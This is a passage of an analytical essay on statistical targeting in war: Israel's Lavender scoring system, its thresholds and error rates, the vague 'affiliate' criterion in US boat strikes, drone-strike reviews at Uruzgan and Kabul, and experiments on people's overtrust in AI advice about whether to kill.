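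The best evidence that the army used such scores is a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software for finding "new terrorists". His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, show that the software learned from files on Hamas operatives and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. His lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives. The figure of 37,000, the error rate, the contents of the training data and the changes to the cut-off all rest on the unnamed officers' accounts, some of them on the account of only one officer.

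### Who counted as an operative

Human Rights Watch found that the software in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where someone has examples of a group's members but no examples of non-members. A spam filter, by contrast, normally learns from both junk and good mail. In Gaza, the army had files on some militants, and everyone else was a mixture of civilians and militants it did not know about.

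From such data, a computer can estimate how likely a person with certain traits is to be on the list of known members. To get the chance that he is a member at all, it has to divide by *c*, the share of all members who are on the list:

P(member, given his traits) = P(on the list, given his traits) / *c*.

Suppose the army has listed a tenth of Hamas's fighters, and 5 per cent of the people with some pattern of calls and travel are on the list. If the listed fighters are a random sample of all Hamas's fighters, then half the people with that pattern are fighters. The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto derived this relation in 2008.

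B.'s remark about junior operatives suggests that they were not. If the army had mostly followed senior men, the software learned how senior men behaved and was then used to find recruits, who may behave quite differently. The army also could not easily have known *c*. Lavender's scores were therefore probably more useful for ranking people than as probabilities, and a score of 70 did not necessarily mean a 70 per cent chance that someone was a militant.

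The list also seems to have included people who were not militants. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when it trained Lavender, and counted employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as operatives. These included civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble, and who have special protection under the law of war. Once their records were among the examples, a rescue worker's habits counted as evidence that someone was an operative. Those habits might include taking calls at all hours and travelling to places that had just been bombed. The source worried mainly that other civilians with similar communications would then get high scores too.

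In effect, the label "operative" came to cover anyone who communicated like a Hamas employee, and because Hamas ran Gaza's government, its employees included civil servants. Even the American view that membership of an armed group is enough to make someone a target hardly covers a firefighter employed by a ministry.

The officers listed other civilians whom Lavender sometimes flagged by mistake. Some were police officers and militants' relatives, who did communicate with militants, so better data would not have cleared them. These cases fail Kevin Jon Heller's test of legal adequacy. Others had the same name and nickname as an operative, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. In these cases the evidence was inadequate because the incriminating records were somebody else's. If the army tracks the device, for example, it can attribute the previous owner's records to someone who bought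 the phone second-hand.

Nobody outside the military knows exactly which traits Lavender used. The usual examples are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200. The book describes a similar "target machine" but does not name Lavender.

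In peacetime, frequent moves may well distinguish a man in hiding from his neighbours. But on 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. After that, a new address was hardly evidence that someone was in hiding. People also lost their phones, replaced them or gave them to relatives. If Lavender kept counting recent moves and new phones without adjustment, the war would have raised civilians' scores.

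Sariel expected the software to find further traits by itself, which would make a misleading trait harder to notice. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a scholar of international law, gives an example in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026). A program that seemed to recognise wolves in photographs was only checking for snow in the background.

### Lowering the cut-off

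B. told +972 that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that his superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets. To illustrate the effect of lowering the threshold with invented numbers, suppose that 40,000 people score 60 or more, with 10,000 in each ten-point band.

| Cut-off | People marked | Civilians among them | Precision | Civilians among the last 10,000 added |
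|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 97% | 3% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 17% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 60 | 40,000 | 13,000 | 68% | 70% |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 makes the list 50 per cent longer and triples the number of civilians on it. Precision falls only to 80 per cent because it is averaged over the whole list, including all the more certain cases. But 40 per cent of the people added, whose lives depend on this decision, are civilians.

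With a fixed model, choosing the number of targets also fixes the error rate. A commander can decide how many wrong names he will tolerate and accept however many targets that leaves, or decide how many targets he wants and accept the errors. If B. is right, the army at least sometimes started from the number of targets. Even a constant daily quota would push the cut-off down, because once the air force has attacked the people with the highest scores, the next targets will have lower ones.

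The demand for targets came from Israel's political leadership. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total covers every kind of target, including buildings that a separate system called the Gospel helped to find, so it doesn't show how far Lavender's cut-off moved.

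B. also said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they didn't really endanger soldiers. A single score combines how sure the army is about a man with how closely he is tied to Hamas. Someone who is certainly a policeman and someone who may or may not fire rockets could both score 60, and a cut-off would treat them the same way.

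### What the 10 per cent error means

The officers said that before the army approved general use of the list, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. This was a better test than the NSA's for SKYNET because it measured precision directly.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them were wrong. If the staff found 30 mistakes in a check of 300 people, sampling error means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 names.

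3,700 mistakes among all of Gaza's residents would be a false alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender could still be far more precise than SKYNET, because militants are much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda's couriers were in Pakistan.

But it is unclear what the staff counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the check in one place as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but in another it says that the 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained the software, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified. Suppose that 15 per cent of the people who passed the check had no fighting role. Then about 77 per cent of the list (0.90 × 0.85) would be fighters, and roughly 8,700 of the 37,000 would be civilians under the ICRC's guidance.

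The result also applied only to the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. In the invented table, they would have found 90 per cent at a cut-off of 80, but that figure would have been out of date once someone chose 70. The list presumably reached 37,000 names when the cut-off was low or the definition broad, so the error was probably above 10 per cent then. The army would have needed a new sample after each change to measure the error, and +972 describes only one sample.

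If the checkers relied on the same files and intercepts as the software, they would have missed any mistake in those records, such as a phone attributed to the wrong man.

Even at face value, the 90 per cent figure falls just short of the 91 per cent that Seth Lazar's simple rule requires if killing a civilian is ten times as bad as sparing a fighter. It is also an average, so the figure for people near the cut-off was probably well below 90 per cent. One officer described the army's reasoning as "you know that statistically it's fine". Critics of statistical evidence reject this kind of inference from a group to an individual, and here it fails even on a calculation that accepts group evidence.

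### From a name to a house

To attack someone on the list, the army also had to find him. Officers said the army linked people to their family homes, then used software to track thousands of them at once and alert a targeting officer when one came home. One such program was called "Where's Daddy?". Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm other technical details.

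The tracking added another proxy, since the software followed a phone and the army treated the phone's location as the man's. B. said that most of the mistakes he attributed to Lavender happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else. The sample check could not have caught these errors when the phone changed hands after the check. Human Rights Watch adds that neither phone masts nor a handset's GPS data alone can locate a phone accurately enough for a precision attack.

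People could be added to the tracking system fairly informally. One source said that when attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative, a decision that seemed serious to him only in retrospect.

Attacking people at home also meant that a more accurate list would have saved relatively few civilians. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the air force destroys 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and Lavender is right about 90 of the men. The strikes kill 1,000 relatives and ten wrongly marked men, or 1,010 civilians in all. With a perfect list of 100 names, they would still kill 1,000. The errors matter, because ten households would have died with no fighter among them, but most of the civilian deaths follow from the decision to bomb family homes.

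The officers said that strikes also required an estimate of civilian deaths, and that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 for each junior suspect. The military denies that its directives ever automatically approved a fixed number of deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that, even on the officers' account, a high score did not by itself authorise a bombing.

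### Woodcock and Rehak, and the case for scoring

In June 2026 Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published *Automating civilian harm*, a legal and technical analysis of Lavender. They explained it that September in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Like Human Rights Watch, they identify Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Woodcock says that the score reflects "membership in or closeness to" militant groups. She says Lavender works at an early stage of targeting, and its results pass through coordination systems into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops.

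They conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law of war. According to *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), the German version of the interview, they want such systems shut down immediately. Rehak goes further in a talk summary for Bits & Bäume (2026), a German technology conference, and calls civilian harm the actual goal of these systems.

Their legal conclusion is well founded if the officers are right about how the army used the scores. The duty to verify a target applies to each attack, and a sample shows only how many people on a list are civilians, not which ones. An army that bombs everyone above the cut-off knows it will kill some civilians by mistake. The argument is weaker against an army that uses scores only to decide whom its analysts should investigate, as the Israeli military says it does. Rehak's claim about the goal would need evidence of what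 commanders intended, which a learning method and an error rate don't show. The pair also rely on +972's reporting for much of what they say about Lavender's data, so their analysis doesn't independently confirm that reporting.

B. made the best argument for scoring. He said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Another officer argued that an army at war can't spend analysts' time on every junior militant and has to accept some mistakes. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's related claim that the Gospel finds targets faster while reducing civilian casualties. In a Media Line interview carried by The Jerusalem Post, the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott said that AI can help planners choose a weapon and a direction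 of attack that spare neighbouring buildings. That is a good use of software, but it does little to show whether the man in the targeted building is a fighter.

B. may be right that a grieving soldier would have chosen worse. He didn't mention that an army can also record a score's cut-off and test the results, whereas an angry analyst's standard of suspicion can slip without anyone noticing. To benefit from this, the army would have to test each new cut-off and reject any that fell below a set precision, however urgently commanders wanted targets.

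Whether Lavender increased the killing depends on what the army would have done without it. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, thinks the destruction might have been the same and that nobody can know. Ben Daniel argues that the software made killing on this scale possible and made it look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Netanyahu reportedly responded to the shortage of approved targets by saying to bring down buildings anyway, which partly supports GRIP's doubt. But finding and attacking thousands of junior suspects at home would have been very hard under the old procedure, in which one officer built one file.

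Several officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes. One thought the practice had lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the others' statement that approval came two weeks into the war. The officers attributed the change to American pressure, the destruction of most of Gaza's homes, and a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and none of them mentioned Lavender's error rate.

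## Affiliation as a criterion in the United States boat strikes

In the American campaign against alleged drug boats, the vague word "affiliate" can loosen the targeting criterion as much as a lower cut-off score could.

The campaign began on 2 September 2025, when US special forces attacked a boat carrying 11 people between Venezuela and Trinidad. About 45 minutes later, a second strike killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The military has since attacked boats across the Caribbean and eastern Pacific under the name Operation Southern Spear.

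The attack on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the government had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on 5 December killed two people and brought the Associated Press's count of the dead to at least 248. UPI had counted at least 249 before that strike. Outsiders can't check these totals properly. Even the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a report to Congress, took its figures for April to June 2026 (at least 19 boats and 56 dead) from public statements. US Southern Command, which runs the operation, said it could not release a full list.

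The totals also include missing people. Isacson and Walsh counted 221 dead by mid-July in *Killing Spree*, a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes. Their count includes 23 people who survived the initial attack but were not recovered.

No published evidence shows that an algorithm chose the boats. In an announcement quoted in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), Southern Command justified the December strike by saying that the boat was on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in trafficking.

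### What the order requires

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed a classified directive authorising force against a secret list of 24 "designated terrorist organizations" in Latin America and the Caribbean. On 5 August Pete Hegseth issued an order, also secret, on how to choose targets. According to the Washington Post's account, quoted by Isacson and Walsh, the military needs "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members of a listed group or affiliated with one, but does not have to identify anyone. Officials said they knew who all 11 people on the first boat were, but Senator Mark Warner said they did not know who everyone was on many of the later boats.

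General Francis Donovan, who heads Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military considers both what a boat is doing and who is aboard. In the Lead Inspector General's summary of his testimony, the people aboard must be members of a listed group, while in Isacson and Walsh's summary, affiliation is enough.

In June 2026, while questioning Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Senator Tim Kaine disclosed that the military uses three targeting criteria. He was not allowed to name them, but said that "evidence of narcotics on the boat" was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul added that the criteria don't require weapons either. The Washington Post had reported six months earlier that officials judged affiliation partly by the presence of drugs, along with the boat's route and intercepted communications. Both accounts may be right, since drugs could count as evidence of affiliation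 without being necessary, in which case a boat with no drugs aboard could still meet all three criteria.

### How far "affiliate" reaches

An official told Congress that only one of the 11 people on the first boat was a member of a listed group. The military classed the other ten as affiliates.

The government has not published a definition of affiliation. People who attended a classified briefing told The Intercept they had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. Representative Sara Jacobs said officials told her that an affiliate could be up to three "hops" from a member, which would include a contact of a contact of a contact. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the briefers never explained the term's upper or lower limit. Jacobs and Smith are political opponents of the administration, and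 the public can't check what the briefers told them. Still, their accounts fit the classification of the first boat's passengers and crew.

Three hops can cover a lot of people. Suppose a member of a listed group has 20 regular contacts in a coastal district, and each person reached adds ten new people to the network. The 20 contacts lead to 200 more people, who lead to another 2,000. One member would then have 2,220 potential affiliates, enough to include a whole fishing village. Kevin Jon Heller rejected "consorting" with militants as a signature, and this test is even looser, since a man two or three hops away may never have met a militant.

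Requiring more certainty would do little to fix this. If officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a man is a member and an 85 per cent chance that he is only an affiliate, they are 95 per cent sure that he meets the criterion, even though they think he probably isn't a member.

### Who else would match

Fishermen and smugglers use the same waters, and New York Times reporters on the coasts of Colombia and Ecuador found that their speedboats were often indistinguishable. The reporters also found that whole communities had stopped fishing because they were afraid. Some people do both jobs. "One day they carry marijuana, another cocaine, another fish," the Colombian drug policy researcher Estefanía Ciro told the newspaper. A man who carried cocaine last month could easily count as an affiliate today, even with only fish aboard.

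Passengers are at risk too. People familiar with the traffic told the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism (El CLIP) that boats carrying drugs on the way out often bring passengers back, so intelligence linking a boat to smuggling could be correct even if everyone aboard except the captain was a farm worker going home.

The first boat carried 11 people, which should have raised the possibility that some of them were not drug smugglers. In a study of smugglers detained by US authorities, most were travelling in boats with three or four people. Responsible Statecraft's *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?* calls 11 a strangely large number for a drug delivery of less than 100 miles. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reported that someone at a classified briefing asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett whether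 any of the 11 could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people present. No one has shown that trafficking victims were aboard.

A strike on a boat also requires the attacker to be right about several people at once. If each man aboard independently has a 90 per cent chance of being an affiliate, the chance that they all are is 66 per cent for four men and 31 per cent for 11. The true figure for a smuggling crew is probably higher, because men who work together tend to have the same associates. That reasoning doesn't apply to passengers, who may know nobody else aboard.

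The Coast Guard's record gives a rough idea of how often suspicion of a boat is wrong. Its acting head, Admiral Kevin Lunday, told Senator Paul that one in five vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 had no contraband aboard. Some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard first, and the military may have better intelligence for its strikes. But at the same error rate, about 15 of the first 73 attacks would have hit boats carrying nothing illegal.

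### The dead and the survivors

Reporters have identified only a small share of the dead. El CLIP had at least partly identified 20 of them by May 2026. Relatives are often afraid to talk because they live in towns controlled by criminal gangs or, in Venezuela, by a repressive government.

An Associated Press reporter learned about nine of the dead from people in and around Güiria, a port in the Venezuelan state of Sucre. Most of the nine were on their first or second smuggling trip, for at least $500 each. The nine included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and Luis Martínez, a local crime boss who died in the first strike. These men seem to have worked as smugglers, but their link to a listed group is doubtful. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which studies organised crime, says that Sucre's gangs are not on the list, and that they drove out Tren de Aragua, which is.

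Other cases are more disputed. Trump called the people killed on 15 September 2025 "confirmed narcoterrorists from Venezuela". Colombian state television identified one of them as Alejandro Carranza, a fisherman from Santa Marta, Colombia. The mother of three of his children says he never trafficked drugs. The New York Times noted that he sometimes piloted boats for other people, so he may have carried something illegal, knowingly or not. Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians who died on 14 October 2025, had told their families that they were coming home after months of work in Venezuela. Their relatives have sued the United States. The government has not published the evidence needed to test either its own account or the families' accounts.

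A strike on 16 February 2026 killed eight people from two towns on Mexico's Pacific coast. Residents told the newspaper La Jornada that the boatmen had been carrying petrol and had supplied "you-know-who". If so, they were helping traffickers without carrying drugs, and would probably count as affiliates under almost any definition.

Human Rights Watch (2026) also documented drone attacks on two Ecuadorian fishing boats in March 2026. According to CP24 (2026), the organisation concluded that the United States had some involvement in or knowledge of the attacks, while the Pentagon and the Coast Guard denied responsibility. US involvement remains an allegation, and counts based on US announcements exclude these attacks.

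US forces have rescued three survivors, and all were released without charge. One, Andrés Fernando Tufiño, had been aboard a semi-submersible, a vessel that sits low in the water and has few uses besides smuggling. CBS News reported that Ecuador freed him because it had no evidence of a crime. That doesn't clear him, since Ecuadorian officials told the Washington Post that the Americans had given them no drugs, phone records or anything else to use against him. Smith says he told Pentagon briefers that they seemed to need less evidence to kill someone than to hold him.

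Something similar happened after operations that killed nobody. Bureaucracy Times' *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2026) reports that US forces removed the crews of alleged refuelling vessels, sank the vessels and handed the men to Ecuador. On 5 September 2026, a judge there released 28 of them because prosecutors had not shown evidence of a crime. The judge did not decide whether the boats had served traffickers, and any evidence left aboard had sunk with the boats.

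### War or murder

The government says the United States is in a non-international armed conflict, a war between a state and an organised armed group, with the listed organisations. The Justice Department set out the argument in a secret memo dated three days after the first strike. According to news accounts, the department argues that the groups sell drugs to finance violence against Americans and allied governments, so the strikes are aimed at the cocaine, and anyone who dies is an enemy casualty or collateral damage. Hegseth called the campaign lawful and successful in November 2026, according to Roza (2026), in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*.

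This theory does not fit the targeting criteria well. If cocaine is the military objective, the attacker needs good reason to believe cocaine is aboard, and by Kaine's account the criteria don't require such evidence.

Opponents of the strikes deny that there is a war. A conflict of this kind requires organised armed groups and protracted, intense violence, and Isacson and Walsh argue that traffickers have never fought the United States in any sustained way. On this view, human rights law and criminal law apply, the dead are civilians, and the strikes are murder. *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026) also calls the strikes extrajudicial killings of civilians. Bert is a retired rear admiral in the Coast Guard, which still arrests smugglers in the same waters. Between April and June 2026 it detained 45 suspects and seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine,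 so killing smugglers was hardly a last resort. Rubio replies that interdiction doesn't work because cartels budget for losing 2 per cent of their cargo. His argument is about deterrence, which human rights law does not accept as a reason to kill someone.

The opponents seem to have the better case. The US government's description fits guerrillas such as Colombia's ELN better than it fits gangs that want money, but the ELN is at war with the Colombian government, which opposes the American tactics.

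Meeting the targeting criteria can't settle this dispute, because it shows at most that a man has some tie to a group on the president's list, and listing a group does not start a war with it. Without a war, even a proven cartel boss is a lawful target only if he poses an imminent threat to life. Even in a war, a tie to the group is not enough to make someone a lawful target, as the example of four hypothetical people on a boat shows.

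| Person aboard | Could pass as an "affiliate" | Target under the ICRC's guidance | Target under the Pentagon's Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time gunman for the group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courier hired for one trip | Yes | No | Only if he in effect belongs to the group |
| Man who sells the group petrol | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Passenger who knows the captain | Yes | No | No |

The Justice Department has since gone further than the Manual's membership test. In a publicly available opinion of December 2025 on the military operation in Venezuela, it argued that the United States may kill civilians who are "assisting in war-sustaining activities". That description could cover the courier and perhaps the petrol seller, but not the passenger.

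### The inspector general's evaluation

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of how the military chooses its targets in the region. The stated objective of the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) is to determine whether the military followed "the established framework of the six-phase Joint Targeting Cycle". PBS lists the phases as the commander's intent, target development, analysis, decision, execution and assessment. The office began the review on its own initiative, gave no completion date and will not examine whether the strikes are lawful. It is also evaluating how Southern Command handles intelligence from surveillance. Both evaluations were still under way when the inspectors general issued their report covering July to September, and no findings appear to have come out since.

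A strike on a boat full of passengers could pass this review. Staff followed the cycle if they built a file on the boat, analysed it, obtained a decision from the right commander and recorded the result, however loosely they used the word "affiliate". The review could reveal more about the last phase, assessment, if it examines whether anyone tries to find out who the dead were. Little evidence remains at sea. The Coast Guard searched for survivors after ten strikes between October 2025 and June 2026, and found one living person and two bodies.

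## Whether human review and casualty counts catch the error

How much a review protects people depends on the reviewer's evidence. The Pentagon's inspector general may well find that staff reviewed every boat before the military attacked it. If an officer confirms that a boat is on a smuggling route and that the men aboard have associates who fit the targeting criteria, the officer has rechecked the match to the criteria but learned nothing new about who the men are.

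In the invented valley of 10,000 men, 357 have the signature, and 60 of those are fighters. A reviewer who studies the same video and correctly confirms the signature will approve all 357, as will every later reviewer who does the same, so precision stays at 17 per cent. If the reviewer instead asked an informant who recognises 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the civilians, the informant would confirm 48 fighters and about 15 civilians, raising precision to 76 per cent. This improvement depends on his mistakes being unrelated to the signature. If he accused men because they carried rifles and rode in trucks, he would name many of the civilians the drone crew had already picked out, and most of the improvement would disappear.

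A second look at the same video is still useful for catching a crew's misreadings.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

The fullest public record of people reviewing a target comes from the attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US military is about 2,000 pages long and includes transcripts of the drone crew's conversation. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) used those transcripts to trace how the crew and the soldiers on the ground built the case for a strike.

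A US special forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory, and had intercepted messages about a coming attack. When a gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles away, the team's air controller called them "bad" and said the Americans would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The only link between the vehicles and the messages was that they were in the same area. Type Investigations (2013) reports that the people in the messages were speaking Pashto, while the passengers spoke Dari.

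The controller first planned to have the gunship fire ahead of the vehicles to hold them back. He dropped the plan when the gunship's crew suggested calling in a Predator drone with a better camera, because confirming the presence of weapons would justify destroying the vehicles. Warning fire might have been the better test, since the passengers would have had to react, although soldiers can misread a frightened reaction too.

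The Predator's crew, in Nevada, saw cold patches on the men's chests in the infrared picture. The pilot said that people had been wrapping their weapons in their clothes to hide them. After that, both seeing a rifle and not seeing one counted as evidence that the men were Taliban. The crew eventually reported three rifles, and image analysts at an air base in Florida agreed, but there were no weapons in the vehicles.

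The Florida analysts also reported children, but this time the crew resisted. The pilot asked why they were so quick to call children but not a rifle, and passed the report to the ground as "possible" children. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that a minute after the analysts said a man had helped a child into one vehicle, the pilot told the controller about the "potential use of human shields", because his crew thought they had seen a scuffle in another. Two hours later the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes everyone had settled on "adolescents", although nothing on the screen had changed, and the controller remarked that a 12-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

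The vehicles had turned west, away from the team, and the Americans took the turn as an attempt to outflank the team. When two helicopters opened fire at 8.46, the vehicles had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod.

Many people could have stopped the attack, but Geographical Imaginations shows that most of them received someone else's conclusion and no new evidence. The officer on night duty at the special forces command post in Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks. He watched the video from time to time, acknowledged the reports and did not wake his superiors. Nobody consulted the military lawyers. The ground commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but their crews understood that American troops were already fighting 35 to 50 Taliban.

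The Florida analysts came closest to an independent check. They worked from the same video but were less committed to the strike, and they were right about the children. The crew took the analysts' agreement about weapons as confirmation, but argued with them when they disagreed.

The passengers were Hazaras, members of a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while the American investigators counted 15 or 16. Another 12 people were wounded. The military was slow to report the deaths. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report probable civilian deaths, although drone video showed women and children at the scene. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says two command posts waited 12 hours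 to file a report.

McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or played down any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation. He also wrote that "all parties involved assumed that all adult males were legitimate targets". U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) records that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career. But McHale found no breach of the law of war or of the rules of engagement.

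Holder argues that the crew treated weapons, adult men and threatening movement as requirements to satisfy, and so never discussed whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder does not accuse them of knowingly describing civilians as fighters. The transcripts support the argument well for Uruzgan. It is harder to say whether other crews behave the same way because, as Holder acknowledges, no comparable record of another drone strike is public.

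### Kabul, August 2021

The Uruzgan strike went wrong partly because people saw rifles that weren't there. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota for eight hours and seem to have described most of its movements correctly.

Three days earlier a bomb at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence suggested another attack was imminent. The driver of the Toyota, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He spent the day driving colleagues around the city and filled containers with water to take home. The analysts mistook his stops for an attacker's errands and the containers for explosives. A drone fired a missile at the car when he reached his family's courtyard.

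The warning was a good reason to be suspicious, but only one or two of the many thousands of cars in Kabul would have been carrying a bomb. Eight hours of surveillance did little to correct the analysts' suspicion, because every stop was ordinary and they interpreted each one in light of what they already believed.

According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the strike killed three men and seven children. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and concluded that those involved had believed they were stopping an imminent attack. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law. He left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations, which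 included no punishments.

The military's first reviews had not found the mistake. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", citing what officials believed was a secondary explosion in the car. Reporters from The New York Times then interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office, which showed him and others loading water. The Pentagon admitted its error a week after they published. The reporters were able to find the error without access to the drone video because people who knew Ahmadi could explain each stop.

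Said called for procedures to reduce confirmation bias and for a review of how strike teams check for civilians. One such procedure would be to appoint a sceptic to argue against every strike. At Uruzgan, a sceptic could have pointed out that the vehicles were driving away. In Kabul, a sceptic could have objected that Ahmadi might be carrying water, but would have needed an outside source to show that he was.

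### Experiments on machine advice

Newer systems give the reviewer a recommendation as well as a picture, so it matters whether people overrule the machine when it is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this with a simulated drone mission. In the first, 135 participants watched eight aerial images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the 12 trials, but they didn't know that.

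| | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% |
| Correct answers after it disagreed | 53.8% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time, and their confidence rose by an average of 16 per cent. Across all trials, the worthless advice lowered average accuracy from 72 to about 63 per cent.

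The participants' behavior was understandable. They were unsure of their first answers, had been told that the robot was a trained but fallible partner, and never learned whether it was right. Real analysts have more time and information, but reviewers in a war also seldom learn whether a recommendation was right. The rise in confidence is a reason to be wary of any system that treats agreement between two sources as confirmation.

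*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a cruder test in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Thirty-five per cent chose person C when told that an AI had identified him, but nobody did without that information. Several said they chose him because an advanced AI could not be wrong.

Soldiers may judge an algorithm's advice better than civilians do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task in May 2025. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. They were less prone to trust the algorithm too much or too little than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test. The cadets' training may explain this, though the researchers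 acknowledge that the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, under no pressure to produce more targets.

Even a reviewer who trusts a target list exactly as much as its accuracy warrants can miss its errors. If the reviewer knows that the list is right about 90 per cent of the names and has no other information about any of them, the best guess for each name is that the list is right. The reviewer will therefore approve the whole list, including every civilian on it. In practice, the reviewer may also stop checking the names. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied more on a consistently accurate system than on one whose accuracy varied.

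Sometimes the machine provides an independent check on human judgment. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under stress.

In the best-known example of a hurried review, officers told +972 that names from Lavender received a 20-second check, which mainly confirmed that the target was a man. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They also think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

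The length of the review is disputed, but it matters less than what the reviewer looked at. If the officers are right that reviewers only confirmed the target was male, they could catch a phone that had passed to a man's wife but not one that had passed to his brother, even if they spent an hour on it. The Israeli military says analysts had to examine each target independently. If they did, the value of that review still depends on whether they had evidence from outside the records that produced the score.

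### Counting the dead

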